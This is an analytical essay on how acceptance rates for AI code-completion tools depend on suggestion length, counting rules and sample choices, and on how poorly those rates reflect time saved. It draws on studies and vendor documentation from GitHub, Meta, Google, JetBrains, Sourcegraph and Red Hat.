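Each extra line in a suggestion lowers the acceptance rate, but the amount of accepted code per suggestion rises until suggestions are four or five lines long. A vendor that cuts its suggestions from five lines to one raises its acceptance rate from 33% to 80% but halves the accepted code per suggestion.

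A better model should make longer suggestions. If each line has a 90% chance of being right, the most productive length is nine or ten lines, which gives about 3.5 accepted lines per suggestion but an acceptance rate of only 35 to 39%. More generally, if p is the chance that a line is right, the most productive length is close to −1/ln(p), and the acceptance rate at that length is close to 1/e, or 37%, unless the model is very weak. So a vendor that always chose this length would report much the same acceptance rate after each improvement to its model, while its suggestions got longer. Cognition did something similar with Windsurf's completion model in 2026, when it held the acceptance rate constant and reported a 54% increase in characters per prediction.

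### Five lines, one at a time

Cutting a suggestion to one line halves the output only if the tool then stops. It could instead offer the second line as soon as the developer has accepted the first. Suppose it offers the same five lines one at a time and gives up at the first rejection. The developer accepts the first line with probability 0.8, gets as far as accepting the second with probability 0.64, and so on:

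expected accepted lines = 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41 + 0.328 = 2.69

The tool always shows the first line, and it shows each later line only if the developer has accepted everything before it:

expected suggestions shown = 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41 = 3.36

| What the tool shows | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Expected accepted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, then nothing | 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
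| Five lines in one block | 1 | 33% | 1.64 |
| Five lines, one at a time | 3.36 | 80% | 2.69 |

Splitting the block gives the developer 64% more code, because a mistake in the fourth line no longer leads them to reject the three good lines above it. It also causes more than three times as many interruptions. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this tactic, imagining a vendor that cut its suggestions in half. In this model the tactic sometimes helps, although they thought it would benefit nobody.

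Whether splitting a block saves the developer more time depends on how long each interruption takes. A developer who reads a block from the top and stops at the first wrong line reads 3.36 lines on average, the same as with the split version, so reading time doesn't affect the comparison. Each suggestion also takes a fixed time to notice, pause for and react to. If that time is f seconds and each accepted line saves s seconds, the block saves 1.64s − f and the split version saves 2.69s − 3.36f, before subtracting reading time. Splitting is better when f is less than about 44% of s, or about 2.2 seconds if an accepted line saves five seconds. The acceptance rate rises from 33% to 80% whether or not splitting saves more time.

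The model probably overstates how much a tool gains by splitting suggestions, because it treats lines of code as independent. A tool that correctly guesses the developer's intent in the first line will probably get the later lines right too. If all five lines are always right or wrong together, the whole block also has an 80% acceptance rate, and splitting it only adds interruptions.

If the editor allows partial acceptance, a developer who keeps only the good lines at the top of a block gets the same 2.69 lines from a single suggestion. Bakal and colleagues point out that Zoominfo counts even a partial acceptance in full. The block would have an 80% acceptance rate by that definition.

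A tool can also choose the length of a suggestion by estimating its usefulness. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) describes a system that samples many completions from a language model, treats each one as something the developer might be trying to write, and picks the prefix with the best average score across the samples. In the simplest version of the scoring, each token (a word or symbol) the developer would keep adds a point, and each one they would delete subtracts a point. Under the model above, if everything after the first wrong line has to be deleted, this rule would show three lines, because the third line has a 51% chance of being kept and the fourth only 41%. In tests on existing code, the system balanced correct and incorrect characters better than simpler rules, such as always showing a fixed number of lines. No developers took part in these tests, and the system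 took between a second and a minute to run, which is too slow for suggestions that appear as someone types.

### Ranking the prefixes of 164 correct solutions

A tool that chooses between possible suggestions by their predicted chance of acceptance may end up shortening them, even if nobody intended it to. Mozannar and colleagues expected this, reasoning that a tool with a roughly correct multi-line suggestion could maximise acceptance by showing it one line at a time. They ran an experiment to see whether a model of acceptance would favour short suggestions.

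They trained the model on their Copilot logs, using only the text of the prompt and the suggestion, not the developer's recent behaviour. Given an accepted suggestion and a rejected one, it scored the accepted one higher about 70% of the time. They then took the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. Each problem has a docstring describing what a function should do and a correct solution. The median solution is seven lines long. The researchers cut each solution off after every token, scored each resulting prefix, and recorded which one scored highest. For the solution "return np.mean(x)", the candidates might include "return" and the complete line.

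Every candidate was a prefix of a correct solution, so the best choice was the full solution. But when the prompt contained the docstring and one to three lines of code, the highest-scoring prefix ended in the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the 164 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was only the first token.

If length had made no difference to the scores, about 33 of the winning prefixes would have ended in the first fifth. Nearly all of the excess comes from the 40 problems where the winning prefix was a single token. Without them, the first fifth contains roughly 20 of the remaining 124, about what chance would produce. So the experiment shows that in about a quarter of the problems, a tool that followed the scores would have suggested one word or symbol and stopped, but it doesn't show a steady preference for shorter code.

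When the prompt was only a docstring, the effect disappeared. The winning prefixes were spread almost evenly over all lengths, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of values departs from an expected distribution, showed no significant difference from an even spread (KS = 0.06, p = 0.53). The acceptance model still did poorly, since the winners should have clustered at the full solution and a tool using these scores would in effect have chosen the length at random.

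Mozannar and colleagues call the results "some evidence" of a bias and name two limitations. They trained the model only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, so if Copilot tended to show short ones, that could partly explain the bias. They also represented the text with embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise its content, and these may have distorted the scores in ways that fine-tuning a language model would not. In addition, Copilot probably seldom offered a fragment such as a lone "return", so the model had little data for scoring one. No developer saw these fragments, and many would surely have ignored them.

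GitHub acknowledged in 2025 that its focus on acceptance rate could favour short suggestions, but it gave no figures on their length, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was. The new model it announced in the same post delivered 20% more accepted and retained characters with a 12% higher acceptance rate. If Copilot showed as many suggestions as before, the retained text per accepted suggestion grew by only about 7% (1.20 / 1.12). An early version of the model instead padded its completions with comments.

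### Longer suggestions at Meta and JetBrains

Meta, by contrast, lengthened its suggestions. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company added multi-line suggestions to CodeCompose, an internal tool used by tens of thousands of its engineers. Until then, CodeCompose's suggestions had stopped at the end of the line. The new ones could run to 120 tokens but appeared only in certain places, such as the end of a block of code or just after the first line of a new function, and the tool cut them off at the end of the block.

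Multi-line suggestions made up 16% of the suggestions displayed and 42% of the characters accepted. On average, a displayed multi-line suggestion therefore contributed about 3.8 times as many accepted characters as a single-line one. Both types had an acceptance rate of 29%, so the rate did not reflect this difference.

Meta also tracked keystrokes saved, which it defines as accepted characters divided by the characters the developer typed. The metric rose from 9% to 17%, though longer suggestions account for only part of the increase.

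| Keystrokes saved | Before | After the multi-line release | After a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Multi-line | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Total | 9% | 13% | 17% |

Half of the eight-point gain came with the switch to a model based on CodeLlama-7B, which improved single-line suggestions too. The first four points came over a summer in which Meta also made the tool much faster and added an icon to tell developers that a suggestion was on its way. Suggestion length probably accounts for much of those four points. Dunay and colleagues tested individual features in A/B tests, but these keystroke figures compare successive releases of the product, so they can't show how much of the gain came from length.

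Longer suggestions also take longer to generate. Meta's median multi-line suggestion took two seconds at first, and developers saw fewer suggestions on average because they had typed past the point where one would have appeared. The number recovered after Meta cut the median to 750 milliseconds. Single-line suggestions took 280 milliseconds by then, so the 3.36 single lines in the earlier example would take about 940 milliseconds in total. A vendor can better justify short suggestions if its model is slow.

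Fewer than 0.1% of Meta's users turned multi-line suggestions off, though some complained about them. One wrote that the first lines of a suggestion were often quite good but that it then "gets a bit too ambitious", which is the problem the line-by-line model describes. Dunay and colleagues also accept that developers may sometimes prefer a series of single lines. Cognition found the same disagreement among Windsurf users, some of whom called a model "too aggressive" while others called it "not bold enough".

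Vendors can let developers choose the length of suggestions, but they still set the default. JetBrains' *AI Assistant 2026.2 Help* describes a default mode called "Focused", which offers brief suggestions and filters them strictly. It also describes a separate checkbox for turning off multi-line suggestions. Many users probably never open these settings, so the default will have a large effect on the acceptance rate.

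JetBrains has published figures in which the two kinds of metric give conflicting results. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) compares the company's local completion, which runs on the developer's computer and suggests up to a line, with its cloud completion, which can suggest several. The table gives figures for four of the languages the paper covers.

| Language | Acceptance rate, local | Acceptance rate, cloud | Ratio of completed code, local | Ratio of completed code, cloud |
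|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 42% | 38% | 37% | 46% |
| PHP | 32% | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| Java | 34% | 34% | 42% | 49% |
| Python | 26% | 34% | 25% | 39% |

A team of Go programmers that chose by acceptance rate would pick local completion, even though the share of their code that came from completion would be about a quarter higher with cloud completion. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the cloud model is also about 40 times larger and different developers may use each version. But a larger model should make better suggestions, so cloud completion's lower acceptance rate in Go is hard to explain unless longer suggestions are harder to accept whole.

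Shortening suggestions can also improve them. Before Pavlichenko and colleagues fine-tuned their model for completion, it wrote about 16 lines per suggestion on their benchmark and often ran past the end of the block. Afterwards it wrote seven or eight, and the share of completions that exactly matched the original code rose from 18% to 30%. Further training on examples of good and bad completions shortened its completions again and raised the share to 43%. The training changed more than length, but the researchers concluded that stopping at the right point is crucial.

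### Why longer suggestions sometimes have a higher rate

Developers at Google accepted longer suggestions more often. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reports that they accepted 25% of single-line suggestions and 34% of multi-line ones. Accepted single-line suggestions averaged 21 characters, and accepted multi-line ones averaged 73. Google, like Meta, counted only suggestions that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* later gave an overall rate of 37%, without separating the two types.

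Google's figures are compatible with the argument about prefixes because they compare suggestions made at different moments, while that argument compares a long suggestion with a shorter version of the same suggestion. Google's tool wrote one line at a time and used learned thresholds to decide whether to add another. If the thresholds worked, the tool offered several lines mainly where the code was easy to predict, and a single line where it was not.

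Multi-line suggestions can have a higher acceptance rate than single-line ones even when shortening them would raise the overall rate. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions. In 20 easy places, each line has a 95% chance of being right, and the tool offers three lines. In the other 80, a line has a 70% chance of being right, and the tool offers one. If developers accept a suggestion only when every line is right, they accept 86% of the multi-line suggestions (0.95³) and 70% of the single-line ones. Offering only one line in the easy places would raise the acceptance rate there to 95% and the overall rate from 73% to 75%, but expected accepted lines would fall from 107 to 75.

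Google's figures fit this explanation. Multi-line suggestions supplied 0.6% of new code among the developers who had them, and single-line suggestions supplied 2.6%. Together with the acceptance rates and suggestion lengths, these shares imply that the tool showed only about one multi-line suggestion for every 20 single-line ones over the same amount of code, so it was evidently very selective about showing them. However, the single-line figures come from more than 10,000 developers and the multi-line figures from more than 5,000, so differences between the groups could also have contributed.

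The developer can also choose when a suggestion appears. Red Hat's Ansible Lightspeed makes one only after the developer has typed a description of the task. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher acceptance rate than general-purpose tools have, even though Lightspeed's suggestions average six lines.

Selection also makes it hard to learn from ordinary usage logs how length affects acceptance, and the published results disagree. Zoominfo reported acceptance rates of 33% for suggestions but only 20% for lines, which imply that accepted suggestions were about half as long as rejected ones, although partial acceptances may account for some of the gap. *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024), a user study of Copilot, Tabnine and CodeGeeX, found the opposite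 in one of its tasks, where accepted snippets were longer than rejected ones for all three tools.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers at a large technology company and found no meaningful difference in length between accepted and rejected suggestions. However, a difference could fall below their threshold for a meaningful effect even if an accepted suggestion were shorter than a rejected one 57% of the time and longer 43% of the time. Accepted suggestions also tended to go to developers whose recent suggestions had been longer on average. This could mean that developers like long suggestions, or that the tool writes more for people whose code is easy to predict.

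A vendor could distinguish between these explanations with an A/B test in which the tool generates the same suggestions for everyone but shows some developers only the first line. That group would probably have a higher acceptance rate. The vendor would also have to compare how much code each group accepted and how long the work took.

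## Raising the rate by changing what is counted

A vendor can raise its acceptance rate by hiding or shortening suggestions, which changes what developers see. It can also raise the rate without changing the product, by computing it differently from the same log.

Suppose a tool has 1,000 opportunities to suggest code and shows 200 suggestions. Developers accept 60 and soon delete 15 of those. Fifty of the 200 stay on screen for less than 750 milliseconds, mostly because the developer keeps typing, and developers accept two of these.

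| Acceptances | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | All 200 shown | 30% |
| The 58 visible for at least 750 ms | The 150 visible for at least 750 ms | 38.7% |
| All 60 | Those 60 plus the 92 rejections visible for at least 750 ms | 39.5% |
| The 45 that developers kept | All 200 shown | 22.5% |
| All 60 | All 1,000 opportunities | 6% |

Companies have used all five ratios, and there is a reasonable argument for each. The strict fourth one resembles the "Strong Acceptance rate" that Sahoo and colleagues proposed for Ansible Lightspeed. But a vendor that switched from the fourth to the third could announce a 75% improvement that came entirely from the new formula. Even the last ratio depends on what the vendor counts as an opportunity, since the vendor of a tool that never makes mid-line suggestions could leave those positions out.

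Two figures from Google are even further apart. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that code completion wrote 28.7% of the characters in Google's code over four weeks in March 2025, or 70.6% if pasted text is excluded from the total. Together the figures imply that developers typed only about 12% of the characters by hand and pasted about 59%. The first figure better measures how much of the code came from the tool, and the second how much typing the tool replaced.

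### Time on screen

Meta counts a suggestion only if the editor displayed it for at least 750 milliseconds. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) explains that this threshold ensures developers had a chance to see and understand the suggestion. The reason is sound, because a developer who types straight past a suggestion hasn't really rejected it. By this count, Meta's engineers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions.

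Murali and colleagues call that rate "comparable" to those at Google and GitHub. Google used the same minimum, but GitHub's 2022 definition had none. If Meta had counted every suggestion it displayed, its rate would probably have been lower, since developers seldom accept suggestions that appear only briefly.

Google's current rule, which Tabachnyk and colleagues use, applies the minimum only to rejections, so a suggestion that a developer accepts after half a second still counts. Sourcegraph's *Cody metrics*, which describes how the company measures its coding assistant Cody, has the same rule, shown in the third row of the table. Pressing Tab is good evidence that the developer saw the suggestion, so it makes sense to count quick acceptances. Pressing Escape is also good evidence, but the rule leaves out quick dismissals. If ten of the 48 quick rejections in the example were made by pressing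 Escape, counting those ten would lower the rate from 39.5% to 37.0%.

The one-sided rule is also easier to game. Raising the minimum from 750 milliseconds to two seconds would remove more rejections and no acceptances, so the rate could only go up. Under either version of the rule, distracting suggestions that flash up while someone types barely lower a tool's score. A minimum is legitimate if the vendor fixes it in advance, keeps it the same for every version it compares, and reports how many suggestions the minimum excludes.

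### Repeated displays

A developer who types "B" may see the suggestion "Build()", then type "u", see the same suggestion again and accept it. The acceptance rate is then 50% if the log counts displays and 100% if it counts distinct suggestions. In the example with 200 displays, if 40 were such repeats, counting distinct suggestions would raise the rate from 30% to 37.5%.

Sourcegraph counts each distinct suggestion once, which is fair when the suggestion stays on screen while the developer types. Counting this way would be less fair if a tool brought back a suggestion the developer had already dismissed, because the developer would have to look at it twice.

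The "Build()" example comes from Tabachnyk and colleagues, who built a cache to keep suggestions stable between keystrokes. The cache raised Google's acceptance rate by 17%. Their definition of the rate doesn't cover reused suggestions, so an outsider might suspect that the counting had changed, but the number of suggestions shown went up, and merging repeats would have reduced it. The share of code written by the tool rose too, by 41%, and that measure doesn't depend on how displayed suggestions are counted.

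Double counting can also be a bug. GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026) announced that newer versions of Copilot's command-line tool no longer count the same edit twice, so a customer's counts will shift as developers upgrade. GitHub also warns that some slightly older versions may undercount.

### Suggestions, lines and parts of lines

Zoominfo's two acceptance rates, 33% of suggestions and 20% of lines, came from the same log. Bakal and colleagues acknowledge that under the first measure, a one-line suggestion counts as much as one with hundreds of lines. Counting suggestions is the right way to measure how often an interruption was worth making, but counting lines or characters is better for measuring how much of the tool's output developers wanted.

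Mixing units makes an acceptance rate unreliable. Rohit (2025), a Cursor customer posting on the company's forum, had added the number of Tab suggestions to the number of lines from other features, then divided the accepted total by the suggested total. The result was over 100% for most of Rohit's developers. Someone replied that tabs and lines are different types of metric.

The rate also depends on how partial acceptances are counted. Suppose a tool suggests a 60-character line and the developer accepts only the first word, which has six characters. GitHub's *Glossary* adds partial and full acceptances together, so this is one acceptance out of one suggestion, or 100%. JetBrains counts part of a line as one accepted line, which also gives 100%. Sourcegraph's "weighted" acceptance rate divides accepted characters by suggested characters, which gives 10%.

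Counting a partly accepted suggestion as a full acceptance is defensible if the vendor only wants to know whether the suggestion was of any use. But if the vendor then adds a shortcut for accepting one word at a time, its acceptance rate will probably rise, partly because developers will take one word from suggestions they would otherwise have rejected.

Even within one company, Sourcegraph, the weighted rate has two definitions. Its customer documentation says the rate counts only completions that the developer kept in full for some minutes. *Cody metrics* has no such condition, and recommends the rate because it gives credit for partial acceptance.

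### Developers and languages

*Reading Between the Lines* (2022), the study of 21 programmers that Mozannar and colleagues later drew on, shows how much an acceptance rate depends on who is in the sample. The participants accepted 34.0% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed them. Their individual rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%, with a mean of 36.5% and a median of 33.8%. Excluding a few people with low rates could easily raise the overall rate more than a better model would.

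A vendor might raise its acceptance rate by reporting it for active users only. Swarmia's *Cursor usage metrics*, a guide to a dashboard that tracks several vendors' tools, defines an "engaged" user as someone who accepted a suggestion that day. That definition is reasonable for measuring adoption, but an acceptance rate computed only for engaged users would omit every day on which a developer rejected everything.

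Some exclusions have good technical reasons. Sourcegraph leaves out VS Code users who have another completion tool switched on, because it can't easily tell which tool's suggestion they accepted. These users may be comparing Cody with a rival, and they may be harder to please than the rest. Excluding them makes the remaining users less representative.

The overall acceptance rate also depends on the mix of languages. At Meta, the rate was 22% for Python, 18% for the company's version of JavaScript and 17% for Rust. Zoominfo's developers accepted a smaller share of suggestions in HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL than in its main programming languages. A change in the mix can hide a decline in every language. Suppose developers accept 30% of suggestions in Python and 20% in SQL, and suggestions are split evenly between the two. The overall rate is 25%. If both rates then fall by one point while Python's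 share of suggestions grows to 80%, the overall rate rises to 27%.

A vendor can legitimately report a single rate for whatever languages developers happened to be using. But to show improvement over time, it should report the rate for each language or hold the mix of languages constant.

### What customers see on their dashboards

GitHub and JetBrains both give customers an acceptance rate, but they define it differently. JetBrains' *AI activity and impact*, dated 13 October 2026, sets out its current rules, and GitHub's are spread over several pages of its documentation.

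| | GitHub, code completion | JetBrains, overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Suggestions | Lines |
| Part of a line accepted | One acceptance | One accepted line |
| Minimum time on screen | None given | None given |
| Edits made by agents | Left out | Included |
| Developers missing from the data | Those with telemetry off or older software | Those with older software |

The treatment of agents makes the biggest difference. When JetBrains' own agent, Junie, or OpenAI's Codex changes a file, JetBrains immediately counts all the changed lines as accepted, and subtracts them only if the developer rolls them back. The rollbacks it lists are all clicks on particular buttons and don't include deleting the code by hand. For Anthropic's Claude Agent, by contrast, the developer accepts or discards the changes after the run.

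Suppose a company's developers accept 250 of the 1,000 lines offered by code completion, a rate of 25%. They then start using an agent, which writes 9,000 lines, and they roll back 450 of those. The overall rate rises to 88% (8,800 / 10,000), although completion is no better. JetBrains describes the overall figure as an indication of the "general quality, relevance, and trust in AI suggestions", but it also provides separate charts for agents and in-editor features, which customers should use instead.

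The list of tools counted can also change. A December 2025 edition of the guide, JetBrains' *AI Activity and Impact* for IDE Services, covers Junie and Claude Agent but not Codex. A company that switched from this edition's rules to the set that includes Codex could see its overall rate rise just because Codex was added.

GitHub's "code completion acceptance rate" covers a narrower set of activities, but customers who try to reproduce it can easily get a different figure. GitHub's *Reconciling Copilot usage metrics across dashboards, APIs, and reports* gives the formula as acceptances divided by generations, and the exported totals include chat in both counts. Each block of code in a chat answer counts as a generation, and clicking its Copy button counts as an acceptance, but selecting the code and pressing Ctrl+C does not. If developers accept 300 of 1,000 completions and 50 of 500 chat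 blocks, the completion rate is 30% but the totals give 23%. To get the 30% figure, the customer has to select only the rows for code completion.

Customers who divide GitHub's count of lines added by its count of lines suggested can get a ratio above 100%, because GitHub includes agents' edits in the first count but not the second. GitHub never presents this ratio as an acceptance rate, and both counts are useful separately.

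Dashboards that combine data from several vendors can count different things for each. Swarmia's acceptance rate for Cursor excludes Tab completions, while its rate for Copilot, described in *GitHub Copilot activity breakdown*, counts only in-editor completions. A manager who compared the two rates would be comparing different kinds of product. The Copilot page also defines the rate by lines as lines suggested divided by lines accepted, presumably reversing the two by mistake.

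### Comparisons within one product

Published rates from different companies differ in most of these respects at once. Google reported 45% for 2025, Zoominfo 33% for Copilot and Meta 22%, but these figures can't be used to tell which company had the best tool. Similar rates are just as hard to interpret. Bakal and colleagues noticed that Zoominfo's rates were similar to those of other companies and wondered why. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the companies counted different things.

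In the Codeium post that proposed the semicolon trick, Matt calls comparisons of acceptance rates between products "meaningless". Matt still defends the rate as an internal signal, provided other factors stay constant and the team also watches measures such as latency and the number of suggestions.

An A/B test comes close to meeting those conditions, because the vendor counts both groups in the same way. In one such test, with more than 2,500 developers in each group, Google gave its model more relevant context from the developer's open files. The acceptance rate rose by 5%, but the tool showed 5% fewer suggestions because longer prompts made it slower. Developers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before. Yet the share of code written by the tool rose by 11%, so the accepted suggestions must have been longer. The acceptance rate was useful here because Google reported it with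 the other two figures.

An acceptance rate can mislead even when its definition stays fixed. A faster model may show many more suggestions between keystrokes, and a rule that counts only suggestions displayed for at least 750 milliseconds would then exclude most of the extra rejections. In that case, the vendor should check that the result also holds without the rule.

### What a vendor should disclose

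Publishing the raw counts helps, because customers can then do the division themselves. GitLab's *Code suggestions*, for example, lists shown, accepted and rejected suggestions as separate metrics. But counts also depend on definitions. For an acceptance rate to mean anything to an outsider, the vendor has to state:

- whether it counts suggestions, lines or characters, and whether it uses the same unit above and below the line;
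- whether it divides by everything shown, by suggestions visible for a minimum time, or by opportunities, and what it calls an opportunity;
- whether any minimum time also applies to acceptances and active dismissals, and how many suggestions it excludes;
- how it counts a suggestion that appears more than once;
- how much credit it gives for partial acceptance;
- whether an acceptance still counts if the developer deletes or undoes the code, and how soon it checks;
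- which developers, editors and software versions the data covers, over what period, and whether the rate is pooled or an average of individual rates;
- which languages and features it includes, with separate rates for completion, chat and agents;
- what has changed in these definitions since the last published figure, with the new figure computed both ways.

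## How well acceptance tracks usefulness to the developer

Even if a vendor disclosed all of this, readers still wouldn't know whether developers accept the suggestions that help them. The log records a keypress, and developers press Tab for several reasons. They also get some use out of suggestions they never accept.

### What a Tab press can mean

| What the developer does | What the log records | Did the suggestion help? |
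|---|---|---|
| Presses Tab and keeps the code | Acceptance | Probably |
| Presses Tab and corrects part of the code | Acceptance | Yes, if correcting it was quicker than writing it |
| Presses Tab to read the code in place, then deletes it | Acceptance | Usually not |
| Presses Tab from habit and finds a mistake later | Acceptance | Usually not |
| Types out the suggested code by hand | Rejection | Often |
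| Takes an idea from the suggestion and writes something else | Rejection | Yes |
| Keeps typing without reading the suggestion | Rejection | No |

Developers may accept code before judging it because grey ghost text is hard to read. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen et al., 2024) notes that programmers often accept a suggestion to see it with normal formatting, then delete it at once or check it later. The paper adds that programmers sometimes reject suggestions by accident.

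It is also common to accept code that is only close to right. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool called Clover that records what students do just after pressing Tab. On average, each of the 55 students pressed Tab and left the line alone 17.1 times, pressed Tab and immediately edited it 17.7 times, and pressed Tab and immediately deleted it 0.6 times. An ordinary log would count all of these as acceptances. (A few heavy users pull the averages up.)

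Rejections are harder to interpret, because a developer who takes an idea from a suggestion usually leaves no trace in the log. Clover can detect one such case, in which the student types out the suggested line character by character. Hutchison and colleagues call this a "slow accept". Of the 55 students, 34 did this at least once, but there were only 71 slow accepts in total, while the average student ignored 36 suggestions. In 53 of the 71 cases, the student then immediately changed the line.

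These counts can't measure how much students gained from suggestions they didn't accept. Clover looks for exact matches, so it would miss a student who copied the structure of a line but used a different variable name. It would also count a student who was about to type that line anyway and gained nothing from the suggestion.

### What Ansible users did after accepting

Sahoo and colleagues followed accepted suggestions on a much larger scale. Their tool, Ansible Lightspeed, writes code in Ansible, a language for automating IT systems. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the 3,910 people in their data who used it on more than one day received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 40,938 of them (65.9%). The researchers then compared each accepted suggestion with the code the user kept.

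| What users did with an accepted suggestion | Suggestions | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Edited less than half of it | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Edited less than half of it, but changed the module | 306 | 0.7% |
| Edited half of it or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

The stricter "Strong Acceptance rate" counts only the first two rows, which make up 49.1% of all suggestions shown. A changed module counts as a rejection because the module carries out the task and the settings below it depend on that choice. A quarter of the originally accepted suggestions don't count under the stricter rate, mostly because users deleted them.

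Sahoo and colleagues say they can't tell why users deleted so many suggestions. Users may have found the grey text hard to review, and often accepted suggestions only to get a better look at them. They may also have been trying out different descriptions of a task and discarding the results, some of which might have helped them find a better description.

The stricter rate also excludes some useful suggestions. Sahoo and colleagues examined 1,710 accepted suggestions in which users had edited the module name. In 346, the user had replaced the module's full name with a shorter name for the same module, often with little or no other change. In at least 211, the user had reorganised the code around the suggestion, and the suggestion may have prompted them to do so. Counting all of these as accepted would raise the stricter rate by less than one percentage point, so they matter much less than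 the deletions.

Both rates cover only the 37% of the tool's 10,696 users who came back after their first day. Poor suggestions were probably not the main reason the others left, since two-thirds of the negative comments came from people who couldn't get the tool to work and 16% were about the suggestions. But a user who disliked the first few suggestions and never returned could not lower the acceptance rate.

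The 65.9% is also hard to compare with the rates of ordinary completion tools, because Lightspeed's users ask for each suggestion. In the RealHumanEval study, participants were three to ten times more likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it.

Sahoo and colleagues believe their stricter rate is closer to what users would call accepting a suggestion, which is plausible, but they didn't test whether it predicts how much time the tool saves.

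### A faster model with a lower acceptance rate

Mozannar and colleagues measured both acceptance and time in a study of 243 people, about 80% of them computer science students. Each participant had 35 minutes to solve as many programming tasks as possible in an online editor. The tasks included short algorithm puzzles, data manipulation and changes to existing code. One group had no AI, three had completions from different models, and three had a chat window with versions of the same models. A later group had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models received the task descriptions only if participants typed them in, so they had to infer what the participant wanted, as completion tools usually do.

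Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table compares the three models the researchers tested in both forms. CodeLlama-7b and CodeLlama-34b are a smaller and a larger version of a Meta model, and GPT-3.5 is an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Completions accepted | Chat messages with code copied | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
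| GPT-3.5 | −78 s | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 s | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 s | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

A team choosing between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller one (9% against 5%), although participants with the larger one finished each task 74 seconds sooner on average. The results aren't precise enough to show that acceptance rate favoured the worse model. The difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance (p = 0.19). If the three completion groups saw similar numbers of suggestions, the larger model's 5% comes from fewer than 90 acceptances by about 30 people. The times also combine the completion and chat groups, and the larger model's 64-second saving over no AI was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

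The difference in speed was clearer for chat alone. Participants with the larger CodeLlama finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). Yet they copied code from a slightly smaller share of its answers, so the copying rate did not reflect the improvement in speed.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 gives stronger evidence that differences in acceptance rate are a poor guide to differences in time saved. Participants accepted GPT-3.5's completions three times as often as those of the larger CodeLlama, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001), but the time savings differed by only 14 seconds per task.

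Acceptance did rank the models in the same order as participants' ratings of their helpfulness, which fits the results of GitHub's 2022 survey. It was also highest for GPT-3.5, the best of the three. A metric that ranks the best model first but puts the other two in the wrong order still has some value, though three models are too few to say how often it would succeed.

Participants' comments help explain the larger CodeLlama's low acceptance rate. Of the responses from those given its completions, 54% mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for the smaller model and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Programmers can dismiss these almost instantly, so they lower the acceptance rate a lot but waste little time, while a plausible suggestion with a subtle mistake raises the rate and can waste minutes. Accepted code from the larger CodeLlama also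 stayed in participants' files more often than code from the smaller one, so these two models ranked the same way by retention as by task completion time.

The study used short tasks, and its completions varied randomly in length from 10 to 120 tokens, so many stopped in the middle of a definition, which a commercial tool would avoid. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks participants completed in the 35 minutes.

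### Attention checks in a programming class

A developer who presses Tab from habit will accept bad suggestions along with good ones. Hutchison and colleagues tested for this by having Clover offer some misleading lines. For example, a student who needed "count++", which adds one to a counter, might see "count--", which subtracts one. A student who accepted the misleading line failed the attention check. The students were taking their second programming course at Temple University and had an hour to solve a standard exercise. The researchers didn't tell them about the checks in advance.

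Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab failed more of the checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built in, because students can fail a check only by accepting a suggestion. Accepting every suggestion would mean failing every check, and a student could pass them all by accepting none, even without reading the suggestions.

The result is still some evidence about the students, because the correlation would have been much weaker if many of them had accepted good suggestions freely but caught the misleading ones. A better analysis would compare how often each student accepted misleading lines with how often they accepted ordinary ones. Students who paused longer before acting on a suggestion tended to fail fewer checks, but that correlation was only −0.26.

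The correlation between the Tab acceptance rate and performance on the exercise was −0.10. With only 55 students, the true relationship could be anything from moderately negative to weakly positive. The measure of performance was also crude. Twenty-two students wrote code that passed all 26 tests, and the class average of 10.4 implies that the other 33 passed almost none. The study therefore can't show whether careless acceptance made students' programs worse.

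### Predicting acceptance without seeing the suggestion

If acceptance depends heavily on the person, a model should be able to predict it without using the suggestion's text. Jiang and colleagues built such a model with their data from 113 developers. It uses each developer's acceptance record over the previous seven days, the project's record, the average length and timing of recent suggestions, and the version of the code editor.

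The researchers trained the model on the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It identified 86% of the suggestions that developers went on to accept, and 86% of its predicted acceptances were correct. Its overall accuracy was 97.3%, but a model that always predicted rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, because the error rates imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would be right half the time, the model was right 92% of the time.

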